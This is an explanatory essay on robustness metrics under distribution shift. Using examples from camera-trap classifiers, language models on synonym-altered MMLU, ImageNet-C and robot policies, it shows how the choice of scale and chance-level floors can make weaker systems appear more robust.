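# Whether a smaller performance drop under distribution shift shows robustness or only a weaker system

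## Why a small drop is ambiguous

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it processes later. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, usually makes more mistakes after such a shift. Researchers measure the effect with two tests. The first uses original, or in-distribution, data, which are new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The second uses shifted, or out-of-distribution, data, which are examples of the same task from a different distribution. The drop is the score on original data minus the score on shifted data, in percentage points.

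The most common score is accuracy, the share of test items that the system gets right. The error rate is the share it gets wrong. A system's accuracy may drop only slightly because the shift has little effect on it or because its accuracy was already low, so a smaller drop does not by itself show that a system is more robust.

### A classifier at new cameras

Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras in the field and use classifiers to name the animals in the pictures. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, tried six neural networks on 47,279 such pictures from 36 places in Alberta's parks. The pictures fall into 55 classes, mostly species, with a few extras such as hikers and vehicles. For the original data they set aside a random tenth of all the pictures, so the networks had already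 seen the test places during training. For the shifted data they held back a fifth of the places altogether, trained on the rest, and repeated this five times with a different fifth. (Each network therefore went through training again for the second test, and the comparison is between two trainings of one design.)

| Network | Accuracy at known places (%) | Accuracy at new places (%) | Drop (points) |
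|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 95.6 | 68.7 | 26.9 |
| Xception | 95.4 | 68.5 | 26.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 94.0 | 65.1 | 28.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.1 | 64.3 | 28.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 92.9 | 63.5 | 29.4 |
| NASNetMobile | 91.0 | 63.7 | 27.3 |

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) explains, in a review of earlier work, that a fixed camera photographs the same background each time and classifiers learn to exploit it. The problem persists with newer models, and *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that headline accuracy routinely falls when a classifier is first used in a new setting.

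In the table, NASNetMobile loses 27.3 points and InceptionV3 loses 28.9, but InceptionV3 still classifies more pictures correctly at the new locations. An ecologist who chose NASNetMobile for its smaller drop would end up with slightly more mistakes.

The size of the drop also depends on the new data, so a single drop describes a system only under one particular shift. The species classifier in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained on pictures from ten American states, scored 96.8% on the original data and between 36% and 91% on collections from elsewhere, a drop of 6 to 61 points. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several network designs across collections of chest X-rays, and the pairing of training and test collection affected the drop more than the choice of network did.

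The difference between two published scores also doesn't always measure the effect of the shift alone. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a wildlife classifier scored 0.991 on original data and 0.902 on shifted data, both in F1, a measure that balances missed animals against false identifications. The classifier was given ready-cropped animals for the first score, but whole pictures were used for the second, so a separate detector had to find the animal first, and it failed in 1.6% of cases. Some of the 9-point difference may therefore be due to the detector rather than the shift.

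### From 80 to 75, and from 90 to 76

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the ambiguity with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the original data and 75% on the shifted data, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The first model loses 5 points and the second loses 14, but the second is still one point more accurate on the shifted data.

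Taori and colleagues would like to call the first model more robust because accuracy on the original data is a confounder. A model that is better at the task in general tends to do better on the shifted data too, so a high shifted score reflects both general skill and resistance to the shift. Ranking the models by shifted score alone counts the second model's general skill as robustness.

Subtraction does not fully solve this problem, because the drop may depend on a model's starting score. Every test has a ceiling, the highest score it allows, which is 100% when all the labels are right and a little less when some are wrong. The second model starts nearer the ceiling, so it has more points to lose. Its error rate rises from 10% to 24%, while the first model's rises from 20% to 25%. The second model's errors more than double, but it still makes fewer than the first. Conversely, a system that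 scores at the ceiling on two easy tests shows almost no drop, regardless of how it would perform under a harder shift. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's shifted score with the score predicted by a trend across many models, and call the difference effective robustness.

The second model is the better choice for data like the shifted test set, because it gets one more item in a hundred right. Someone who expects a stronger shift of the same kind might prefer the first, guessing that the second, which has already lost 14 points, will keep losing accuracy faster. That guess is reasonable, but results from one shifted test set cannot confirm it.

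### A system that guesses

Chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 25% on a test with four answer options and about 1.8% on the 55 classes of the Alberta pictures. A system that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25% on both the original data and any shifted data with the same four options, so its expected drop is zero. Ranking systems by their drop would therefore place this one ahead of both models in the last example, even though it has learned nothing.

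The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) treats robustness as independent of performance, so a model with very poor scores still counts as robust if those scores are consistent across datasets. This definition is coherent but a poor guide to choosing a system, because it ranks random guessing above any trained classifier whose accuracy can drop under a shift.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) argue in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* that a weak predictor can degrade little "simply because it had little to lose". They tested systems that predict where a vehicle will be a few seconds later, including a deliberately naive one that sees only the vehicle's own past path, with no map and no other traffic. One test held back roads with an unusual layout, mostly long and straight. On those roads, the naive predictor's typical error at the end of the path fell from 8.04 to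 7.68 metres, while that of Wayformer, a much stronger system, rose from 2.72 to 2.93 metres. The naive predictor looks more robust if only the change is compared, although its error is still more than twice Wayformer's.

The same problem affects systems that are somewhat better than guessing. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how well true statements can be separated from false ones using a language model's internal states or its answers, and how fast this separation declines as typos, odd word order and translation make the text less familiar. Their measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Three Llama models started between 0.94 and 0.98, but a fourth, the smallest, started at 0.59. They left it out of their comparison of model sizes because its shallow decline would give "a false impression of robustness". When they asked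 the models directly whether simple statements were correct, the smallest model's score declined with a slope of −0.12, compared with −0.71 for the next larger one.

The floor at chance accuracy can also distort the comparison. ImageNet-A's creators chose its photographs because one network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs all score near chance on this set. For those models, the drop is roughly the original score minus a constant, so weaker models automatically have smaller drops.

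### Three questions behind the word "robust"

Part of the disagreement is about what "robustness" means. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without defining the term precisely. They report that the existing European standard for neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, while computer vision researchers have used the word for plain performance on held-out test data. An auditor who followed the first usage would choose the model that drops from 80% to 75%, and one who followed the second would choose the model that scores 76%.

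It helps to ask a more specific question than which model is more robust. For example, a park agency choosing a classifier for new cameras needs the one that scores highest on the shifted data, regardless of its original score or the size of its drop. That is the second model, by 76% to 75%.

Sometimes the operator has only the original score and must plan around it, for instance by deciding how many pictures staff will have to check by hand. The most useful system is then the one whose original score best predicts its shifted score. An operator who relied on the first model's 80% would be off by 5 points. With the second model's 90%, the error would be 14 points, and the plan would allow for 10 errors in every hundred pictures when 24 occur. The first model is therefore better for this purpose, which reverses the ranking. A system that guessed would have an even more predictable score, so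 predictability alone does not make a system useful.

Researchers who develop training methods usually want to know which method protects against the shift. The four scores are not enough to determine this, because the answer depends on what the same model would have scored without the method. Suppose the developers of the first model, which scored 80% and 75%, used a method meant to protect it. Without the method, the model might have scored 80% and 68%, in which case the method added 7 points on the shifted data. But the model might equally have scored 88% and 79% without it, in which case the method cut the drop from 9 points to 5 but lowered both scores. Taori and colleagues warn about this second case, in which a method improves a measure of robustness but offers no benefit because it lowers both accuracies.

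The first two questions sometimes have the same answer. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. CogACT completed 94% of its tasks under normal conditions and 58.3% under disturbances, while AVA-VLA completed 95% and 49.7%. CogACT therefore did better under disturbances, and its original score was also the better predictor of its shifted score. Since the two started almost level, CogACT's smaller drop cannot be due to a much lower starting score. These results do not answer the training question, because the two are different models and their success rates do not identify what made CogACT more robust.

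### What else can produce a small drop

At least five explanations can lie behind a small drop, and several can apply at once.

- The system may really resist the shift. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), two agents built on language models, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, both scored 64.0 on one undisturbed benchmark, and under disturbances Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much.
- The original score may lie near chance level. A system at 30% on a four-option test can lose only 5 points before it is guessing.
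- The original score may be free of inflation by memorised test items, while a rival's is not. The Alberta cameras took five pictures a second apart, and a random split can put near-copies into both training and test data, which raises the original score and enlarges the drop.
- The shifted test set may be easier or have better labels. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, moved an X-ray classifier from an American hospital to two in Hanoi and saw its AUC rise from 0.829 to 0.893, which they consider consistent with cleaner labels there.
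- The drop may be small by luck, because any test set is only a sample. When *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) changed the visual style of screens for models that locate on-screen elements, 378 predictions got worse and 320 got better, and the net loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Memorised items can also make the drop look smaller than it is, by raising the score on the shifted test data. Fergus found that 1,039 of the 21,640 pictures he had collected as shifted test data, or 4.8%, were already in his training archive. He removed every sequence that contained one of them.

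Some of these explanations are easy to exclude for NASNetMobile and InceptionV3, the two networks in the Alberta camera study. Both score above 63% at the new places, where guessing would give 1.8%, so chance level doesn't explain the difference. Both were tested on the same pictures, so neither had an easier test. Near-copies could still matter if one network memorised more of them than the other. Luck is harder to dismiss, because NASNetMobile's drop is smaller by 1.6 points, while each network's accuracy at new places had a standard deviation of about 6 or 7 points across the five groups of held-back places. Because all the networks were tested on the same groups, comparing them group by group might be more precise, but Schneider and colleagues published only the averages and their spread.

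## How the choice of scale decides which system looks robust

An engineer can compare a system's original and shifted scores by subtracting one from the other or by dividing them. The engineer can also count errors instead of correct answers, or first subtract the points that guessing would earn. Each method rests on an assumption about how far an equally robust system would fall from a different starting score. When two systems have very different original scores, that assumption can decide which looks more robust.

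### Five measures and their assumptions

Let *a* be a system's accuracy on the original data, *s* its accuracy on the shifted data and *c* the chance level, all as fractions between 0 and 1. In the table, a reference system falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four answer options. The last two columns show what a system that starts at 60% or 95% would have to score on the shifted data to count as equally robust.

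| Measure | Formula | Reference system | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | a − s | 10 points | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| Relative drop | (a − s) / a | 12.5% | 52.5% | 83.1% |
| Share retained above chance | (s − c) / (a − c) | 81.8% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − s) / (1 − a) | 1.5 | 40.0% | 92.5% |
| Fall in log-odds | ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(s / (1 − s)) | 0.54 | 46.7% | 91.7% |

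The five answers span more than 10 points in both columns. A system that falls from 95% to 88% is more robust than the reference when measured by the drop, the relative drop or the share retained above chance, but less robust when measured by the error ratio or the log-odds.

Comparing systems by their performance drop assumes that they are equally robust if they lose the same number of points under the shift. This assumption cannot hold for systems near chance level, because they have few points to lose.

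Comparing relative drops is fair only if a shift takes the same share of the score from equally robust systems. This assumption also fails near chance. If the share were an eighth, a system that only guesses would have to lose an eighth of its correct guesses, but a shift doesn't change how often it guesses correctly.

The share retained above chance, (s − c)/(a − c), avoids this problem. Here *a* is a system's accuracy before the shift, *s* is its accuracy after the shift, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose the shift spoils a randomly selected share *q* of the items, so that every system can only guess on them, and leaves the others unchanged. Shifted accuracy is then s = (1 − q)a + qc, so the drop is a − s = q(a − c). Stronger systems lose more points, but only because they had answered more of the spoiled items correctly before the shift. The share retained above chance is 1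 − q for every system.

Comparing systems by the ratio of error rates means assuming that the shift multiplies every system's errors by the same factor. This makes sense for systems with few errors, where going from 1% to 2% doubles the work of correcting them. It fails for weak systems, since multiplying a 70% error rate by 1.5 would put it above 100%.

In a common model of tests, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the item's difficulty. If a shift makes every item harder by the same amount, every system's log-odds fall by that amount. The resulting drop in percentage points is largest for systems near 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds takes one system from 50% to 38%, and another from 95% only to 92%.

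Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%, and the first is more robust on all five measures. Their trend line across many models is an alternative to these measures because it estimates the expected fall from data instead of assuming it.

### Synonyms in a multiple-choice test

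Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, gave 23 language models two versions of MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge with four answer options per question. One version was the original. For the other, they had a language model replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average. (Rearranging the sentences without changing the words cost only 1.6 points.)

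The table shows three of the models. Kostić and colleagues published the original accuracy and the drop, and the other columns are calculated from those two numbers.

| Model | Original (%) | With synonyms (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Share retained above chance | Error ratio | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 76.4 | 9.7 | 11.3% | 84.1% | 1.70 | 0.65 |
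| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 51.0 | 7.0 | 12.1% | 78.8% | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| gemma-3-1b | 38.8 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 7.0% | 80.4% | 1.04 | 0.12 |

The performance drop, the error ratio and the log-odds all rank gemma-3-1b as the most robust of the three models and GPT-OSS-120b as the least. The share of above-chance performance retained ranks GPT-OSS-120b first and Llama-3.2-3B last. The relative drop ranks gemma-3-1b first, GPT-OSS-120b second and Llama-3.2-3B third.

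The same drop in accuracy can look small or large depending on the scale. GPT-OSS-120b's accuracy fell by 9.7 points, which means it lost 11% of its correct answers and made 70% more errors.

Some of the assumptions can't hold for models this far apart in accuracy. If the synonyms had multiplied gemma-3-1b's errors by the same factor as GPT-OSS-120b's, gemma-3-1b would have got 104% of the questions wrong, so the error ratio isn't a fair way to compare these two. That doesn't make the share retained above chance the right scale, because log-odds can also account for guessing. If we subtract chance accuracy, c, from the numerator of the odds, so that a / (1 − a) becomes (a − c) / (1 − a) for both the original and shifted scores, the log-odds fall by 0.70 for GPT-OSS-120b, 0.39 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.26 for gemma-3-1b, which again makes GPT-OSS-120b the least robust by this measure.

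### Whether larger models are less robust

The 23 models range from about 0.3 to about 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop on MMLU. They take this to suggest that larger models are less robust on this task.

Two of the smallest models scored too low on the original questions for their small changes in score to be evidence of resistance to synonyms. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, where guessing gives 25%, and lost 0.9 points. The smallest model, gemma-3-270m, scored 13.3% and gained 0.3 points. A score that far below chance probably means that the model often failed to answer in the required format.

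Recalculating the correlation from the 17 models with public sizes gives the same 0.84, and leaving out these two models lowers it to 0.73. Chance-level models therefore explain only a small part of the pattern. The choice of scale matters much more, as the same calculation for the remaining 15 models shows:

| Measure of loss | Correlation with size |
|---|---|
| Drop | 0.73 |
| Relative drop | 0.18 |
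| Share of above-chance score lost | −0.74 |
| Ratio of error rates | 0.92 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.91 |

Larger models look less robust when measured by the drop, and even more clearly so when measured by the error ratio or the log-odds. Size makes little difference to the relative drop. Larger models lose a smaller share of their above-chance score, so they are more robust by that measure. The commercial models, whose sizes are secret, fit this last pattern if accuracy is used as a proxy for size. Eight of the 23 models scored 80% or more on the original questions, and they lost between 14.7% and 17.1% of their above-chance score. The nine that scored between 38% and 70% lost between 17.4% and 23.7%.

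Which of these correlations is evidence about robustness depends on how the synonyms changed the questions. One example question in the paper is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option was originally "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of the theory. In the altered version it became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". Kostić and colleagues had instructed the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but it did not do so here. They do not describe having people check whether the altered questions were still answerable.

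Replacing the name of Maslow's theory with a synonym removes a useful clue only for models that knew the name. If the synonyms made some questions unanswerable, even equally robust models would show the reported pattern, because the drop would equal *q*(*a* − *c*), where *q* is the share of questions made unanswerable, *a* is the original accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. With *q* at 18%, the formula predicts drops of 11.0 points for GPT-OSS-120b (9.7 observed), 5.9 for Llama-3.2-3B (7.0 observed) and 2.5 for gemma-3-1b (2.7 observed).

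This is a rough fit, and it doesn't prove that 18% of the questions were spoiled. The formula also assumes that easy and hard questions were equally likely to be spoiled. Technical terms may be more common in the hard questions, and it was mostly the strong models that had answered those correctly. In that case the strong models would drop more than the formula predicts without being less robust. But if most of the altered questions are still clear to a knowledgeable person, the lost answers are real failures to handle the new wording, and the conclusion about size becomes more plausible. Someone could test this by having experts mark the questions that are still answerable and recalculating the drops on those alone.

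The correlation with size was negative on two other tests, at −0.47 on SQuAD, where a model finds the answer in a passage, and −0.67 on AMEGA, where it answers clinical questions in its own words. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task. The tests also differ in ways that affect the drop. Neither SQuAD nor AMEGA has a 25% floor from guessing, so weak models had more room to fall. On SQuAD, the rewriting model also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, so it had one less way to spoil an item.

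The MMLU results do show that larger models tended to lose more points and still scored higher afterwards. The ranking of the 23 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two versions. Kostić and colleagues also used McNemar's test, which compares a model's answers question by question, and found that the synonyms had a clear effect on 22 of the 23 models. That test shows whether one model's drop differs from zero, so it can't show that one model is more robust than another.

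### AlexNet as a yardstick

The same disagreement appeared in 2019 in ImageNet-C, a well-known image benchmark. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this set of photographs degraded with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The networks tested are now old, but the paper's two measures still show how the choice of scale can change which system looks robust.

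Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, misclassified 56.5% of the images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, which resembles scattered dots. To make the corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by AlexNet's:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

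They then averaged this over the 15 corruptions and expressed it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. This measures performance on the corrupted images and ignores how well the network did on clean ones. For the decline itself, they first subtracted each network's error rate on clean images, at every severity, and then divided:

relative corruption error = (sum of the network's increases in error) / (sum of AlexNet's increases in error)

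| Network | Error on clean images (%) | Mean corruption error | Mean relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-50 do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from higher overall accuracy, and that robustness had barely changed. DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-101 did better than AlexNet on both measures, so some later designs did make progress on robustness.

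Despite its name, the relative corruption error is a version of the drop, because it divides the percentage points a network loses by the points AlexNet loses. It therefore assumes that equally robust networks lose equal numbers of points. AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean images correctly and, averaging its published errors, about 21% of corrupted ones. The corresponding figures for ResNet-50 are 76.1% and about 39%. The drops are close, at about 35 and 37 points, and the falls in log-odds are practically equal at 1.6. But ResNet-50 looks more robust by the share of its score it kept, about 51% against AlexNet's 37%. AlexNet looks more robust by the ratio of corrupted to clean error rates, 1.8 against about 2.6 for ResNet-50. The conclusion that robustness had barely changed is right for two of the five measures, the drop in points and the fall in log-odds.

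AlexNet also had less to lose: under impulse noise, almost 49 of its 56.5 points were already gone.

### Differences that disappear on another scale

Psychologists worked through this problem decades earlier in their study of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In a robustness comparison, the factors are the system and the data, and the interaction is the difference between the two systems' drops.

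Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate how an interaction can depend on the scale with the example of a driver who has 100 km to travel. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h. The interaction appears only when the changes are measured in travel time instead of speed.

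Memory researchers usually don't know the formula that links the quality of stored information to the chance of recalling it, whereas the formula that links speed to travel time is known. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 and 20 seconds, under an easier and a harder condition. Recall falls further in the harder condition, so a researcher might conclude that people forget faster there. Loftus then drew four curves that could link stored information to recall. With two of the curves, forgetting is indeed faster in the harder condition. With the third it is equally fast in both, and with the fourth it is slower. Memory is worse in the harder condition and fades with time under all four curves, so only the comparison of forgetting rates depends on the choice of curve.

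Equal drops can mislead as much as unequal ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to link recall to the amount of stored information. On that curve, a fall in recall from 95% to 70% means a loss of about 8.5 units of information, while a fall from 50% to 25% means a loss of about 6.4, so two groups with the same 25-point drop would have forgotten different amounts.

The order of the scores determines whether a change of scale can remove an interaction. Suppose one system is ahead on both the original and the shifted data, and both systems get worse. Some increasing scale will make their falls equal, and others will make either fall the larger one. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such an interaction removable. If the two systems change places, no increasing scale can remove the interaction, because the system that starts ahead and ends behind falls further on every such scale.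 *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) likewise notes that an interaction is not removable if, on average, a medical treatment helps men and harms women.

The comparisons so far are all removable. GPT-OSS-120b is ahead of Llama-3.2-3B with and without the synonyms, and ResNet-50 is ahead of AlexNet on clean and corrupted images. Accuracy is especially prone to this problem because it is an average of right-or-wrong outcomes and is limited to between 0% and 100%. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and scales with floors and ceilings among the situations where interactions appear or disappear depending on the scale.

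*Buy three but get only two* shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two comparison can never be interpreted without knowing the true scale, which gives a quick check for any pair of systems. For GPT-OSS-120b and Llama-3.2-3B, the three effects are the average gap between the systems (26.8 points), the average drop (8.4) and the difference between the drops (2.7). Strictly, all three should be in the same units, which would halve the last one. The difference between the drops is the smallest either way, so it can't support a conclusion about robustness by itself.

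An interaction can matter even if some change of scale would remove it. Taori and colleagues' two hypothetical models also keep their order, but a scale that made their falls equal would have to count the one point between 75% and 76% as much as the ten points between 80% and 90%. It is hard to think of a reason to use such a scale. *Interpretation of interaction* similarly warns that taking the cube root of a measurement to remove an interaction makes little sense unless the measurement is a volume. The useful question is therefore whether any *reasonable* scale changes the verdict, as ordinary scales do for the language models and for AlexNet.

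Researchers often overlook that an interaction can depend on the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed psychology students and staff three invented experiments, one of which had an interaction that a change of scale could remove, and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about the underlying mental process. Only 4 of 100 recognised in their explanations that the interaction depended on the scale. In a year's issues of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only 4 of 66 significant interactions clearly could not be removed by changing the scale.

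### Two robot policies that change places

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) contains an example of a crossing. It tests robot controllers, called policies, on tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. One part of the benchmark introduces a disturbance while the robot is working, such as a moved object or a brief camera failure. The results cover 17 policies and 20 kinds of disturbance.

| Policy | Undisturbed (%) | Disturbed (%) | Relative drop | Error ratio | Fall in log-odds |
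|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 70.1 | 28% | 13.6 | 2.94 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 21% | 3.9 | 1.60 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 81.8 | 17% | 12.1 | 2.68 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 35.3 | 45% | 1.8 | 1.17 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published success rates. FastWAM starts 4.5 points ahead of π0.5 and ends 3.7 points behind, so it loses more than π0.5 on every measure in the table and would do so on any other increasing scale.

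LingBot-VA succeeds more often than π0 both with and without disturbances, and its success rate falls by about 17 points, compared with 28 for π0. LingBot-VA therefore looks more robust when the drop is measured in percentage points, but less robust when it is measured by the error ratio or the change in log-odds, because its failure rate rises from 1.5% to 18.2%. Most people choosing a robot would still prefer LingBot-VA, and rightly so, because it does better in both conditions.

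A crossing is only as reliable as the two leads behind it. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, another of the tested policies, also change places, with 97.8% against 97.5% before the disturbances and 70.1% against 72.2% after. But a lead of 0.3 points so close to 100% could easily be luck, and without it there is no crossing. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that small differences are very hard to detect when performance is at the ceiling or at chance. FastWAM's lead over π0.5 is larger, though it rests on only eight tasks. Another part of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, in which the change happens before the robot starts, gives some support for this crossing. FastWAM scored 55.9% there and π0.5 scored 66.7%, compared with the same undisturbed scores.

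The crossing also comes from an average over different disturbances. Most of π0.5's advantage comes from changes in task conditions, such as an object or its destination moving, where it succeeded in 60.5% of cases and FastWAM in 43.6%. When the disturbance affected what the robot could see, FastWAM scored 90.7% and π0.5 86.6%. FastWAM stayed ahead in three of the six categories of disturbance, so there was no crossing in those, and which system lost more again depends on the scale.

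### Requiring a minimum accuracy

None of the five measures gives a sensible score to a system that guesses. Even the share retained above chance, which corrects for guessing, is zero divided by zero. One remedy is to call a system robust only if its original accuracy reaches a certain minimum.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) counts an image classifier as robust only if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy on the shifted data. Three models, BASIC, ALIGN and CLIP-ViT-L-14, passed for natural shifts, such as sketches of the objects or unusual weather. No model passed for artificial shifts, such as digital noise.

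The rule excludes guessing, but it does not settle which scale to use. Its second condition limits the relative drop, so it counts a classifier as robust only if it loses at most a tenth of its score, whatever that score is. CLIP-ViT-L-14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet and kept 93.8% of that score under shift, while EfficientNet-L2-NS scored 88.3% and kept 80.7%. Both therefore scored about 71% on the shifted data, yet only CLIP-ViT-L-14 counts as robust. On these figures, someone who needs a classifier for the shifted data has no reason to prefer CLIP-ViT-L-14.

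With a fixed threshold, a small difference can also decide whether a model qualifies. CLIP-ViT-L-14 cleared the 75% minimum by about half a point, while repeated tests of the same model differed from its published results by as much as 6% on some tasks. In this study, no classifier below 75% kept 90% of its accuracy, so the 90% condition alone would have selected the same three models.

For the language models tested with synonyms, a minimum score of 30% would remove the two models at or below chance, and a minimum of 50% would also remove gemma-3-1b. With the 50% minimum, the correlation between size and drop is still 0.64, and the correlation between size and the share of the above-chance score lost is −0.79. Larger models therefore still look less robust when measured by the drop and more robust when measured by the share lost.

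## Comparing a system with the trend across many models

Instead of a fixed measure, Taori and colleagues use a trend line from many ordinary models, trained on the usual data without special protection against distribution shift. A new model counts as robust if it scores higher on the shifted data than ordinary models with the same accuracy on the original data.

### Calculating effective robustness

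The calculation has five steps.

1. Score many ordinary models on the original data and on the shifted data.
2. Convert every accuracy into log-odds, because the models then usually lie closer to a straight line.
3. Fit the line: log-odds of shifted accuracy = *m* × log-odds of original accuracy + *k*.
4. Enter the new model's original accuracy *a* and convert the result back into an accuracy. This is the predicted shifted score, β(*a*).
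5. Subtract the prediction from the shifted score *s* that the model actually achieved.

The result is the model's effective robustness, ρ:

ρ = s − β(a)

Suppose the fitted line has a slope *m* of 0.9 and an intercept *k* of −0.5. A model with 80% original accuracy has log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386. The line then predicts log-odds of 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.5 = 0.748, or an accuracy of 67.9%. The table uses the same line for four invented models. Models A and B are the pair from Taori and colleagues' example.

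| Model | Original (%) | Shifted (%) | Drop (points) | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 5 | 67.9 | +7.1 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 14 | 81.4 | −5.4 |
| C | 30 | 22 | 8 | 22.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 10 | 67.9 | +2.1 |

Model C loses fewer points than model D, but ordinary models that start at 30% also lose about 8 points, so C's small drop is not evidence of robustness. Model D loses 10 points, while ordinary models with the same original score lose 12. The ranking of A and B hardly depends on the invented trend line. B would rank above A only if ordinary models' scores on the shifted data rose by less than one point as their scores on the original data rose from 80% to 90%.

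### When weaker models drop less

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found this trend in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* while investigating whether years of tuning models against the same test images had inflated their scores. They built new test sets of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They drew the pictures from the same sources as the original creators and copied the labelling instructions.

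Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and two straight lines in raw accuracy described the results well:

- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

Both slopes are above one, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.07 to 1.19 and 1.63 to 1.76. The later, better models' gains over earlier ones were therefore larger on the new pictures than on the old ones. If tuning had inflated the later models' scores, those gains should have shrunk, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to differences between the old and new pictures.

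The slope also determines whether weak or strong models lose more points. If shifted accuracy is *ma* + *b*, then

drop = a − (ma + b) = (1 − m)a − b

Whether weaker models lose less accuracy under distribution shift depends on the slope of the line relating shifted accuracy to original accuracy. If the slope is below one, the drop grows with original accuracy, so weaker models lose less. Stronger models lose less if the slope is above one, as on CIFAR-10, where a pre-neural method with 85.6% accuracy lost 12.5 points and the best network, with 98.4%, lost 2.9.

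Recht and colleagues describe the best CIFAR-10 network as more robust because of its small drop. Its drop was 9.6 points smaller than the older method's, but its advantage in effective robustness, measured against the trend line, is less than 1 point. The network scored about 2 points higher than the line predicts from its original accuracy, and the older method scored about 1 point higher.

The slope condition applies to raw accuracy, and the raw slope can change along the trend. The ImageNet results include both cases. (The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.)

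| Model | Original (%) | New pictures (%) | Drop (points) | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.53 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.62 |

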